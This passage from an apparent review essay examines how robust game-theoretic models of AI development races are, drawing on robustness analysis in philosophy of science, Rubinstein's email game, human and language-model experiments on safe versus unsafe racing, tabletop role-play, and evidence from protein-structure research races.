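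### The intersection of independent lies

Any usable model of an ecosystem contains false simplifications, and a result may come from them instead of from the essentials of the model. Levins proposed studying the same problem with several models that share one biological assumption but simplify everything else differently. If the models gave similar results, he called the shared result a robust theorem.

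His example was that species in uncertain environments evolve to tolerate a wider range of conditions. One of his models has two possible environments, another has a continuum of them, and a third adds a simple genetic system. All three support the claim.

Levins also described a case where agreement among models misleads. In a standard equation for population growth, a species that multiplies faster has a smaller average population when its environment fluctuates, and a model of many predators and prey gives the same result. Levins did not accept this as a biological fact because, in both models, a high growth rate has the unintended effect of making a population crash faster when it is too large. Adding a constant rate of outside predation can reverse the result. If the environment can support 100 animals and predators remove 10 percent per period, doubling the growth rate from 0.2 to 0.4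 raises the stable population from 50 to 75.

Orzack and Sober replied in 1993 that agreement proves nothing by itself. Weisberg sets out their argument in *Robustness Analysis* (2005). Modellers can be sure that a shared result is true only if they know that at least one of the models is true, and they almost never know this. Otherwise the result may reflect something the models have in common. For instance, ten race models that assume every precaution slows a team down are no evidence that precautions slow real teams down.

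### Turning agreement into a conditional claim

Weisberg accepts the logic of this argument but thinks it misdescribes the product of robustness analysis, which is a conditional claim. The modeller first looks for a result common to several different models, then for the structure that generates it in each. The modeller then interprets both as statements about the world, in the form "other things being equal, if this structure is present, this result follows", and finally investigates what would prevent the structure from producing the result.

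Weisberg's example is the Volterra principle, that a pesticide which kills both predators and prey increases the proportion of prey. In the simplest model, the ratio of predators to prey averages r·b/m, where r is the prey's growth rate, m the predators' death rate and b the rate at which predators turn food into offspring. A pesticide lowers r and raises m. If r falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and m rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the ratio halves. The principle still holds when the modeller adds a limit on prey numbers and a limit on how fast predators can eat. The simplest model also predicts that the two populations will cycle forever, but it no longer does once prey numbers have a limit.

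On this account, past success in describing populations with equations of this kind supports the conditional claim. Race models have less of this support because game theory has no comparable record of describing rival AI laboratories. Applying the claim to a real case also requires evidence that the structure is present and that nothing else overrides it.

### Which assumptions may fail

Economists rarely know how far an assumption is from the truth. In *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010) argue that the important question is whether the error affects the result. They distinguish three kinds of assumption. Substantial assumptions describe the mechanism the modeller cares about, such as the trade-off between safety and speed. Galilean assumptions remove outside influences, as when a race model has no regulator. Tractability assumptions only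 make the mathematics manageable.

If adding a regulator to a model changes the result, we learn something about regulators. But some assumptions are made only to keep the mathematics tractable, and a result that depends on one of them may be an accident of the mathematics. Replacing the assumption can help test for this, even if the new assumption is also false. In economic geography, a popular model assumes that a fraction of all goods melts away in transit, like an iceberg. Later modellers replaced this with a cost proportional to distance, and industry still clustered in one region under the same conditions. So the clustering depends on transport being costly, which is true, and not on goods melting.

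Kuorikoski and colleagues require the alternative assumptions to be independent, meaning that the modeller has no reason to expect them to distort the result in the same way. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova objected in 2011 that this is rare, because economists take their alternatives from one standard set and tend to choose ones that produce the result. Other assumptions stay the same in every model, so a theorem may look robust only because the models share a framework.

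In their reply, *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012) point out that no model could replace all its false assumptions with true ones, so this cannot be the standard. They add that modellers have every incentive to show that a rival's result is fragile, but concede that robustness analysis will not help a field that never questions its core assumptions. Varying neglected assumptions can reverse a result, as Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) found under some conditions when they relaxed the idealisations in two well-known models of how scientists divide up research problems, in *Robustness and idealization in models of cognitive labor*.

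The dispute has since narrowed. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* grants that the proposed independence condition is not credible, but argues that each successful replacement of an assumption still adds a little confidence. Lehtinen defends a similar position in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*. Showing that a result does not need one assumption makes it more likely that the result depends on the core the models share. Evidence that the core is true still has to come from observation.

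### Do more teams raise the risk?

The race models that vary the number of teams share three assumptions: investing in safety makes a team slower or weaker, the first or strongest team wins a prize, and teams end up in an equilibrium. They differ in how a lead turns into victory, what teams know, whether new teams bring their own resources, and who suffers from a disaster.

The models disagree about whether adding teams raises the risk. It does in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues and, up to four laboratories, in Gan's main calibration. In the 2013 model it usually does, but not when capability matters greatly and each team knows only its own capability. In Polborn's model, adding teams beyond two lowers the risk. The claim that more teams raise the risk is therefore not a robust theorem in Levins's sense.

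The disagreement among models helps show what the claim depends on, but counting models for and against it would be a poor way to settle it. The 2013 model and Polborn's give different results partly because a losing team's carelessness is harmless in the first but can endanger everyone in the second. Whether losers can cause a disaster is a substantial assumption in the sense of Kuorikoski and colleagues, so it needs evidence about how AI systems fail.

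Only one of the three shared assumptions, equilibrium, has been replaced in a model with many teams. Han and colleagues let teams imitate one another instead, and larger groups were still more likely to end up unsafe. This is a stronger check than another equilibrium model would be, because a model of imitation relies on such different simplifications. Kuorikoski and colleagues make the same point about the Volterra principle, which also holds in simulations of individual animals. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models competition without a finish line, but between only two firms. If Miles Brundage was right that many precautions don't slow a team down, all these models could agree and still be wrong about real laboratories.

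### What teams believe about each other's beliefs

Unlike predator-prey models, most race models assume common knowledge of the game, meaning that every team knows the payoffs, knows that the others know them, and so on without end. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein 1989) showed that a tiny departure from this assumption can change the outcome completely.

The example can be modeled as a race between two teams, with payoffs chosen here for illustration. If the technology is safe, a team gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing, whatever the other does. If it is dangerous, a team that races gets 0 whatever the other does, a team that pauses alone gets −2, and both get 1 if both pause. If it were common knowledge that the technology is dangerous, both teams pausing would be an equilibrium, and so would both racing.

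Only Team 1 learns whether the technology is dangerous. If it is, Team 1's computer automatically sends a message. Team 2's computer confirms it, Team 1's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small chance ε of getting lost, which ends the exchange. Each team sees only how many messages its own computer has sent. The chance of danger is 49 percent, the figure in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*. The argument then goes up the chain:

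1. If Team 1's computer has sent nothing, Team 1 knows that the technology is safe, and it races.
2. If Team 2's computer has sent nothing, either the technology is safe or the first message got lost. When ε is 1 percent, the first explanation is about 104 times as likely, so Team 2 races.
3. If Team 1's computer has sent one message and received no reply, either that message got lost or the confirmation did. The first is slightly more likely, because the confirmation can get lost only if the message arrived. In that case Team 2 is in the position of step 2 and races. Pausing is therefore worth at most about half of −2 plus half of 1, or −0.5, and Team 1 races.
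4. If Team 2's computer has sent one confirmation and heard nothing more, the confirmation probably got lost. Team 1 is then in the position of step 3 and races, so Team 2 races too.

The same reasoning applies after any number of messages, so the teams never pause. Yet when ε is 1 percent and the technology is dangerous, at least ten messages arrive 90 percent of the time. Both teams then know about the danger, know that the other knows, and so on for several more levels.

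The argument holds only if a team loses more by pausing alone than it gains by pausing together. If a team lost only 0.5 by pausing alone, step 3 would no longer rule out a pause. The argument also requires teams to follow the chain all the way up, and Rubinstein himself calls the example paradoxical. But it does not depend much on the details of the messages. *Faulty Communication* finds that the result still holds with more realistic timing and with more than two players.

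*A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2007) proves a much more general result. An action is rationalizable if a team could choose it while believing that its rivals are rational, that they believe it to be rational, and so on. Many games have several such actions. According to the theorem, a small change in beliefs can make any one of them the only rationalizable action, and this new prediction then survives further small changes. The change can be confined to beliefs so many levels up the chain that nobody could hope to measure them. Only predictions that hold for all rationalizable actions survive every such change.

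In the RAND payoff table, racing is the only rationalizable action when c = 1, so this problem does not affect the prediction that both countries race. When c = 3, going fast and being careful are both rationalizable, so a prediction of either is vulnerable to it. The theorem also undermines selecting the safest of several equilibria, as Polborn does and as Stafford and colleagues do in reporting their results. Weinstein and Yildiz, in *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games*, extend the result to repeated games, where threats to retaliate can support many patterns of restraint.

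The theorem requires a demanding condition called richness. Roughly, for every action, common knowledge must leave open the possibility that it is best whatever the others do. Penta (2013) argues that this makes the test stricter than necessary in many settings, because players do share some firm knowledge about payoffs. For AI races the condition seems fairly reasonable. Some experts think the danger is negligible, which would make racing best whatever others do, while others think it is so great that pausing would be best whatever others do. The theorem shows only that suitable beliefs exist; it does not show whether real teams are likely to hold them.

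### Directions that need few assumptions

Claims about only the direction of an effect can avoid some of these problems. Levins preferred models that specify only whether one quantity rises or falls with another. Kuorikoski and colleagues note that a proof from such a model shows that the result doesn't depend on a linear relationship assumed for convenience. Economists have developed the idea into monotone comparative statics, the theory behind Milgrom's *Comparing Optima* and Milgrom and Roberts's *Comparing Equilibria*.

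If raising some parameter never makes extra safety more attractive to a team, whatever level it starts from, then the team's best choice of safety never rises. This holds for payoffs of any shape. When the teams are identical, a curve can show one team's best safety level for every level that its rivals might share. An equilibrium in which all teams choose the same level lies wherever this curve meets the diagonal. If a change in a parameter lowers the whole curve, the lowest and highest of these equilibria fall or stay the same. The curve can have almost any shape, as long as it never jumps down as the rivals become safer. This result can be used without assuming which equilibrium the teams will reach.

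The 2013 conclusion about enmity passes this test when teams do not know any capabilities. If a team wins with probability P, its expected payoff is

P × own safety + (1 − P) × (1 − e) × rivals' safety.

Raising e makes losing worse. Extra precautions make losing more likely, so they become less attractive, and the curve moves down. This argument holds for any distribution of capability and any amount of luck, which helps explain why the enmity result has held through so many changes to the model. It does require that precautions never improve a team's chance of winning, so it would fail for precautions that also make a product better.

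The number of teams is harder, because adding teams changes both the gain from cutting safety and its cost. The 2013 model also contains a tractability assumption that affects the answer. Armstrong and colleagues drew capabilities uniformly between 0 and µ, and both Bova and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues kept that assumption. For other distributions, define

crowding at x = density of capabilities at x / chance of a capability above x.

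With no information and no luck, the equilibrium safety level then becomes

s = 1 / (e × average crowding at the second-highest capability), or 1 if that is smaller.

For the uniform distribution, the average is n/µ, which reproduces the 2013 formula. Adding teams raises the second-highest capability. If crowding rises with capability, as it does for the uniform distribution and the bell curve, more teams can never make the race safer. The same condition guarantees this under public information, because it means the gap between the two best teams tends to shrink as teams join. If crowding falls with capability, both conclusions reverse.

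The table gives the risk of disaster in percent for e = 0.5 and an average capability of 0.5. The Pareto distribution used here has an exponent of 2, so a few teams are far more capable than the rest.

| Distribution of capability | No information, two teams | No information, five teams | Public information, two teams | Public information, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Uniform** | 0 | 60.0 | 41.7 | 67.2 |
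| **Exponential** | 0 | 0 | 36.8 | 36.8 |
| **Pareto** | 37.5 | 9.8 | 43.9 | 34.9 |

With a uniform distribution, capability has a ceiling, and adding teams puts the best ones closer together just below it. With an exponential distribution, the expected gap between the two best teams is the same however many teams there are, so their number makes no difference. With a Pareto distribution, the best of many teams is usually far enough ahead of the second best to be careful without losing its lead.

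The 2013 claim about the number of teams therefore depends on how capability is spread among the strongest competitors, even if every other assumption in the model is correct. Data on laboratories' computing power or their systems' performance could help show whether the leaders are close together or spread out, but a handful of laboratories is too few to show much about the shape of a distribution.

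## Experiments with people, language models and role-play

Each model so far assumes that teams choose in a certain way, usually by calculating their best response or copying whoever did better. Researchers can test these assumptions in experiments by setting the payoffs and watching what people do, but such experiments cannot show whether real teams face those payoffs.

### A two-player race for money

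In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Domingos and Han recruited strangers online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Each could see the other's past moves and progress. A race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, which gives an average of nine rounds.

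In each round, both players earned 1 point if both were safe and 2 points if both were unsafe. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The player with more steps at the end won another 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose every point from the race. The chance of this was the maximum risk (10, 60 or 90 percent) times the share of rounds in which that player had been unsafe. At a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had been unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 percent risk. Losers faced no risk, and one player's setback did not affect the other's earnings.

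The table gives the expected points of players who make the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| **60%** | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| **90%** | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

At 10 percent, two unsafe players do slightly better than two safe ones, so private and joint interests do not conflict. At 60 and 90 percent, two safe players do far better. If players can only be always safe or always unsafe, both playing safe and both playing unsafe are equilibria at those two levels.

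### The preregistered tests

Domingos and Han preregistered the study in May 2024, recording their hypotheses before collecting data. They expected people to play more safely at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent. They also expected a person's general attitude to risk to predict unsafe play, and to matter more at 90 percent. They measured this attitude beforehand by having each person choose among six gambles.

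The data supported neither hypothesis. Of 471 recruits, 340 finished the experiment, and the main regressions use 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs, from the second round onwards. Participants played unsafe in 56 percent of these decisions at both risk levels. Given the sample size, a difference of more than about six percentage points between the two risk levels is unlikely. The choice of gamble did not predict unsafe play at either level.

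The first of these null results is stronger evidence against imitation than against equilibrium. With only the two constant strategies, the set of equilibria is the same at 60 and 90 percent, so equilibrium theory does not require play to change. Imitation favours the strategy with the larger combined payoff against the two kinds of rival, which is unsafe play at 60 percent (75.8 points to 64.4) and safe play at 90 percent (64.4 to 19.0). A population of imitators should therefore have switched from unsafe to safe play.

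Domingos and Han added the 10 percent risk level after seeing the first results, and participants at that level played unsafe 64 percent of the time. In simple comparisons, this rate is significantly higher than at the 60 percent (p = 0.027) and 90 percent (p = 0.016) risk levels, although the figure caption gives the direction backwards. These comparisons wrongly treat the two players in a pair as independent. The regressions account for the dependence between players and show no significant difference between the 10 percent level and any other. Domingos and Han suggest that the history of each race explains the variation better than the risk level does, but the differences are insignificant even in the regression that leaves history out.

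The three groups also differed in nationality. South Africans made up 69 percent of the sample at 10 percent risk, 23 percent at 60 percent risk and 43 percent at 90 percent risk. Domingos and Han ran the risk levels one after another, between June 2024 and July 2025, instead of assigning people to them at random. The regressions adjust for nationality, but they cannot adjust for everything else that changed over a year of recruitment. Although the game was designed to show that private danger makes players more careful, the evidence for this effect is therefore weak.

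### Following a rival and falling behind

Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in the data. Such exploratory findings are less certain than preregistered ones, because a researcher who tries many comparisons will find some patterns by chance. The table gives the main coefficients from two of their regressions and from the mixed-effects model they had preregistered for the question about risk attitudes.

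| Predictor of unsafe play | Without first-round choice | With first-round choice | Preregistered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rival was unsafe last round** | 0.640 (p = 0.001) | 0.607 (p = 0.002) | 0.282 (p = 0.057) |
| **Each step ahead of the rival** | −0.238 (p = 0.113) | −0.296 (p = 0.048) | −0.286 (p = 0.064) |
| **Each step ahead, extra effect if the player was unsafe last round** | 0.448 (p = 0.016) | 0.466 (p = 0.011) | 0.350 (p = 0.083) |

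The clearest pattern is that players tend to play unsafe after a rival does. The coefficient of 0.640 corresponds to nearly double the odds of unsafe play, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 65 percent. In the preregistered model, which lets each pair have its own general level of unsafe play, the coefficient falls by more than half and just misses the usual threshold for significance. Part of the association may therefore come from pairs that were reckless throughout, rather than from players responding to the rival's latest move. But pairs were matched at random, so a pair may also have become reckless because its members influenced each other over several rounds.

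The evidence on race position is weaker than the paper's title implies. The coefficient for position is significant in only one of the three columns, and it describes players in pairs where both had just been safe. Adding up the terms of that regression gives the effect in the other situations. Each step of lead lowers the log-odds of unsafe play by 0.30 if both players were safe in the last round and by 0.08 if only the rival was unsafe. It raises them by 0.17 if only the player was unsafe and by 0.21 if both were. Being behind therefore goes with more unsafe play only among people who had just played safe. Among people who had just played unsafe, those in the lead were more likely to do so again.

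Some of this arises because unsafe moves are faster, so habitually unsafe players tend to be ahead. That could hide a real effect of falling behind. Domingos and Han acknowledge that their estimates are associations and do not isolate the effect of a single move.

Even a real effect of position could come from the payoffs rather than from fear. A player who is sure to lose earns 1.4 more points per round by being unsafe, whatever the rival does, and faces no risk, while a player with a comfortable lead has 100 points to protect. Someone who cared only about money would therefore take more risks when far behind. As in the 2013 model, a loser's recklessness has no downside, so the experiment cannot show how players who are behind would behave if their own accidents could ruin them.

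The experiment tests how people respond to a private risk and to a rival whose moves they can see. Every race had two players with the same information and no stake in each other's safety, so the experiment does not test the 2013 conclusions about enmity, information or the number of teams. No one played without a rival, so it also cannot show that competition itself made people reckless.

### A model fitted afterwards

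Domingos and Han then built an evolutionary model of the game. It includes the always-safe, always-unsafe and conditionally safe strategies of Han and colleagues, and adds one that starts unsafe and then copies the rival's previous move. Always playing safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels once the copying strategies are available. A player who starts with one unsafe move and then copies a safe rival finishes half a step ahead and wins with very little risk.

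When the risk is 90 percent, the only equilibrium is for both players to start safe and then copy each other's previous move. Against a rival who always plays unsafe, a player using this strategy stays half a step behind to the end. That player misses the prize but keeps the payoffs from each round, while the winner will probably lose everything.

With strong imitation, the model predicts unsafe play in 99.2, 98.0 and 1.9 percent of decisions at the three risk levels, whereas people played unsafe in 64, 56 and 56 percent. In the version that best fits the data, imitation is very weak, and a player copies someone who earned 50 points more with a probability of only 62 percent. This version also adds a 5 percent chance of trying a strategy at random. If all four strategies were equally common, half of all moves would be unsafe whatever the risk, because each strategy has a mirror image. The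 fitted model thus gets close to human behaviour by making payoffs matter little. It describes noisy play reasonably well, but the fit is weak evidence for the four strategies, which Domingos and Han chose after seeing how people behaved.

### Patent races and costly effort

Economists have run race experiments for much longer, mostly on competition for patents. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested a model by Harris and Vickers in which two firms invest over several stages. Tied competitors did invest more as they neared the end, but this may have been part of a general tendency to invest more with progress, which the theory does not explain. The gap between competitors mostly did not affect investment as predicted. Leaders invested no more than close followers, and the race did not turn into a monopoly as the gap widened. Zizzo concluded that support for the theory was limited.

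A later experiment, *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, found that effort was highest among tied players, lower among leaders and lowest among followers. This contrasts with people speeding up when they fall behind, but the payoffs differ. Investing in a patent race costs money whether or not it leads to victory, so a distant follower has good reason to give up. In the game of Domingos and Han, unsafe play earns more in every round and carries no penalty for the loser. A model that treats speed as spending may therefore predict that followers give up, while one that treats it as a risk borne only by winners predicts that followers act recklessly. Which model applies to an AI laboratory depends on who bears the consequences of its haste if it loses.

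### Spending too much to win

Contest experiments offer a larger body of evidence. In the simplest kind, the lottery contest, each player's chance of winning equals that player's share of total spending. With n players and a prize V, each spends

V × (n − 1) / n²

in equilibrium, or a quarter of the prize when there are two players. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reviewed 30 studies of this kind and found significant overspending in 28. The median excess was 72 percent, and the excess in those 28 ranged from 10 to 256 percent.

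Mistakes explain part of the overspending. In one experiment with four players and an equilibrium of 22.5, people who could spend up to 60 spent 29.3 on average, while people who could spend up to 40 spent 21.0. Those averages are close to the 30 and 20 that random choices would produce. However, *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments* (Chowdhury and Marini, 2024) notes that analysis of the same 30 studies shows overspending rising with the amount people have available only up to a point. People also seem to enjoy winning for its own sake. When Sheremeta offered a prize of zero, more than 40 percent of participants still paid to compete, and they tended to be the ones who had spent most on real prizes.

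If laboratories' leaders feel the same way, a race model that includes only the money or power at stake will underestimate the gap between winning and losing. In the 2013 model, a wider gap would mean higher enmity and less safety. Sharing the prize would also help less, because the pleasure of coming first is hard to share.

Models predict the direction of changes in effort more accurately than the amount of effort. Sheremeta (2018), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, reports that total effort rises with the prize and the number of contestants, and falls when luck matters more. These effects correspond roughly to those of enmity, the number of teams and decisiveness in race models. The review therefore gives some support to the idea that a model can correctly predict whether effort rises or falls while being badly wrong about how much effort people make.

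The result about the number of contestants is less reassuring when examined in detail. Sheremeta (2013) describes an experiment by Lim and colleagues with two, four and nine players. The table converts their figures into percentages of the prize.

| Players | Predicted spending per player | Actual spending per player | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 25.0 | 32.5 | 65 |
| **4** | 18.8 | 30.2 | 121 |
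| **9** | 9.9 | 32.6 | 293 |

Total spending rose with the number of players, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that each player will spend 60 percent less with nine players than with two, but participants did not cut back at all. Polborn's model becomes safer with more teams because each team has less to gain from a small cut in safety. If real teams respond to extra rivals as little as these participants did, that safety benefit could disappear.

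How much people overspend also depends on the type of contest. Sheremeta notes that average effort comes close to the prediction in rank-order tournaments, where the highest total of effort and luck wins. The race model of Emery-Xu and colleagues has this form, subtracting safety from capability before adding luck, so the 72 percent excess from lottery contests should not be applied to it. None of these experiments measures safety directly. Participants who overspend waste their own money, whereas a team that cuts safety may put everyone in danger.

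### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse*, an August 2026 paper whose co-authors include Domingos and Han, has language models play the same game. It tests two models from OpenAI, three from Google and two from Anthropic, mostly by having copies of a model play each other. It also refits the earlier regression to the published human data and reproduces the coefficients to within about 0.002. This makes a coding error unlikely, but it is not a second test of the findings, because the data are the same.

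A model can reply "unsafe" in the correct format without having understood the game. The researchers therefore built an audit of 41 questions about the rules, the payoffs and the state of play, but they report its results for a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, a small one from 2024. Across 685 answers, it was right 97 percent of the time when recalling the rules and 100 percent when looking up the payoffs of a single round, but only 37 percent when reconstructing the state of a race, 22 percent when updating that state after a move, and 17 percent when calculating an expected payoff. A model can therefore know the rules and still fail to follow the race. These results are weak evidence of how well the seven newer models follow it, and finding out would require auditing them.

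A language model's choices can change with the wording even when the game stays the same. In one test, the researchers replaced the words for safe and unsafe with the letters P and Q and presented the game through different stories. Six of the stories led to different play from an abstract description when P meant safe, but none did when Q meant safe. Over a whole race, the share of unsafe moves differed by up to 34 percentage points. The researchers do not treat this as evidence about strategy, because the model failed the comprehension check, updating the state of the game correctly only 12.5 percent of the time. In another test, a card with the arithmetic already worked out raised unsafe play from 52 to 61 percent, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

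The models also differ greatly from one another. The table gives the percentage of unsafe choices at each level of maximum risk. The human figures start at the second round.

| | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 64 | 56 | 56 |
| **GPT-5.4-nano** | 58 | 50 | 57 |
| **GPT-5-nano** | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 84 | 71 | 63 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite** | 100 | 80 | 70 |
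| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 100 | 72 | 54 |

Claude Opus 5's behavior changed the most with the level of risk. It chose unsafely in nearly every decision at the lowest level and in almost none at the highest.

GPT-5.4-nano comes closest to people in this table, but it plays differently. When the researchers trained a statistical model to predict each next move, the rival's previous move carried 48 percent of the predictive weight for people and only 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Sonnet 5 was close to people on this measure, at 51 percent, but it played unsafe only 22 percent of the time in the first five rounds, against 56 percent for people.

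People also played in more varied ways. The researchers found 11 common patterns in 760 sequences of play, though some sequences fit none of them. People used all 11 patterns, while Claude Opus 5 used only two.

### Group size and assigned personalities

The races with three to five players used only the two OpenAI models, with ten races for each combination of model, group size and risk level. GPT-5-nano was unsafe in 16 percent of decisions with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe in 84 to 87 percent at every group size. Neither model showed the steady rise with group size that a simple reading of the 2013 conclusion would suggest.

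These runs would be a poor test of that conclusion even if they had shown a clear trend, because the payoffs change with the number of players. A round in which everyone is safe earns each player 1 point in a two-player race, 0 in a four-player race and -0.2 in a five-player race. The instructions also get longer with more players, and there was no matched set of two-player races for comparison.

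A player's position had no consistent effect. Without an added personality, GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices in 20 percent of decisions when leading and 33 percent when last, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. When the researchers described the company's executive as someone who likes large gambles, the pattern reversed, and the model made unsafe choices in 63 percent of decisions when leading and 50 percent when last. The researchers suspect that this is again because unsafe play helps players get into the lead, not because leading makes them less safe.

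The personality described in the instructions affected the models' play far more than their position did. Changing the description from the most cautious to the most daring raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A researcher could therefore get nearly any level of recklessness from some models by rewriting one sentence of the instructions. Among people, measured attitude to risk was almost uncorrelated with unsafe play (−0.015).

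This is the main obstacle to using such runs in place of experiments with people. If the result depends on a description, researchers must first know which description fits the people or firms in question, and the runs cannot show this. Running more races would not help, because repeated runs of one model are more like asking one participant many times than testing many participants. Language models resemble firms even less, because firms have boards, investors and staff who disagree, and they can be sued. At present, language models are more useful for finding ambiguous instructions or faulty payoffs before a study with people begins.

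### Role-playing a race to advanced AI

Role-play lets players take a much wider range of actions, but researchers give up control over the payoffs. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes lessons from 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Players usually form four teams, two representing the American and Chinese governments and two representing technology companies such as Microsoft or Tencent. The teams race to build AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

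Each turn covers about two years. A team divides its research effort among projects on a map of possible technologies and chooses up to two other actions. These can be almost anything, from a treaty proposal to a cyberattack, and teams can keep them secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often with dice. If a team deploys the most advanced AI, a final roll that reflects earlier safety work determines whether the AI is safe.

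When all research was public, companies almost always ended up racing. They put much effort into persuading governments that safety mattered but often neglected it in their own research. No team in any of the 43 games delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, though the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Some groups did agree to pause before reaching that level of AI, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that this often led to better outcomes. Agreements to slow down or develop the technology jointly occurred in only a few games, and at least one party usually broke them secretly.

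Most race models leave out several things that happened repeatedly in the games. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Theft of research was common, so a lead built over several turns could vanish in one. Chinese companies and the Chinese government tended to act as a single team, while American companies often hid things from their government. The same race may therefore be between two states or four teams, depending on how closely companies and governments cooperate.

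In the 2013 model, the runner-up can respond to a leader only by cutting its own safety. If sabotage is also possible, a wide lead may be less reassuring than it looks in the public-information results, since a team with no hope of catching up has the most to gain from an attack. This hypothesis comes from role-play, and a modeller could test it by adding the option to attack.

### Why the games cannot settle what would happen

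Some of the recurring outcomes follow from the rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies would outpace governments unless the governments acted early, so the finding that governments react too slowly is partly an assumption of the game. Several teams often reach the most advanced AI in the final turn. Each then rolls separately, and one unsafe system is enough to cause a bad ending. Under these rules, each additional team that finishes adds risk, as in the models where each team carries an independent risk. Teams may also see little point in delaying deployment when the session is about to end and nobody will face the consequences.

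The three facilitators whose recollections make up the study influenced the evidence at every stage, because they helped to design the game, decided the results of players' actions and co-wrote the paper. They learned from one another between games, so their impressions are not independent. They completed a written record for only 17 of the 43 games. A fourth author, an outside expert in eliciting judgments, had each facilitator list observations separately before they compared them. This reduces the pressure to agree but cannot recover observations that nobody wrote down. The findings therefore use words such as "often" and "quite a few" without counts to support them.

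The players were also far from a random sample. They came mostly through word of mouth, largely from groups interested in AI strategy and risk, and at least 39 games included someone working or training in the field. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about catastrophic AI. The players' refusal to delay deployment is more striking because such people might be expected to be unusually cautious, but they may have been acting out what they thought a ruthless company or government would do. The facilitators noticed that even American players struggled to switch between playing a Democratic and a Republican president, and most participants had no experience of leading a Chinese company.

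The games had no comparison group, so they cannot show what caused any of these outcomes. For example, companies raced when research was public, but without knowing how often they raced when it was secret, we cannot attribute the racing to publication. A designer could test for causes by randomly assigning similar groups to two versions of a game that differ in one rule, such as whether teams can inspect each other's research, and having people who do not know the hypothesis score the results.

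## Evidence from real races

Real races have the high stakes that experiments lack, but close rivals are not randomly assigned to teams. If a laboratory drops a safety test while a competitor is catching up, it may be reacting to the competitor, or it may have learned that the test was useless.

### Separating competition from everything else

To show that competition reduces safety, a study needs competition that varies for reasons unrelated to safety, a direct measure of safety, and a similar group that faced less competition. Without that group, researchers may blame competition for changes that affected everyone.

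Counts of AI laboratories and release dates cannot show whether competition reduces safety investment. Suppose the number of laboratories doubles in three years and the time between releases halves. A more valuable technology could explain both, because it attracts new laboratories and gives each one a reason to hurry even without rivals. Better tools could also shorten development. Release dates measure speed rather than safety, and a laboratory that automates its tests may complete the same testing in two weeks instead of eight. Every laboratory also faces the added competition, so there is no comparison group without it.

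### Biologists racing to publish

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets more credit than the second. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, model this as a race in which taking longer improves the work but increases the risk that someone else publishes first. Important projects attract more rivals, so scientists rush them. In the model, a larger prize affects how long scientists take only by attracting more rivals, because it raises the rewards for good work and for coming first in the same proportion.

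The field is unusually easy to study because a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, scores each structure's quality on objective measures that authors cannot manipulate. Hill and Stein measured a project's importance by predicting its citations from facts that scientists knew beforehand, such as which organism the protein came from. For comparison, they used publicly funded consortia that try to map as many kinds of protein as possible and care less about being first. The consortia publish papers on 19 percent of their structures, while other teams publish on 83 percent.

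The first part of the table compares projects at the 90th and 10th percentiles of importance, and the rest covers competition more directly. Quality is measured in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Time taken | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| **Important and unimportant projects, ordinary teams** | 2.4 months shorter | 0.7 lower |
| **The same, minus the difference among consortia** | 4.3 months shorter | 0.4 lower |
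| **Structures in an actual race and all others** | 5.1 months shorter | 0.02 lower |
| **Human and other proteins, given a 3.3-point higher chance of a race** | 2.0 months shorter | 0.2 lower |

The comparison with the consortia is the most convincing evidence. If important proteins were simply harder to solve, the consortia should have had the same trouble with them. The quality of their work did fall on important projects, but by much less.

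However, structures that were actually in a race were hardly worse than the rest. Hill and Stein explain that they can observe whether a race took place but not how threatened each scientist felt, and that this noise pushes the estimate towards zero. They therefore estimate the effect indirectly, using human proteins, which attract more rivals because of their medical value. But noise in the measure of competition should shrink the estimates for time and quality in roughly the same proportion. To explain the gap between the direct and indirect estimates, it would have to shrink the effect on time about 12-fold and the effect on quality nearly 400-fold. There must be another cause: perhaps stronger teams end up in races and make up for haste with skill, or perhaps human proteins differ in some way unrelated to competition.

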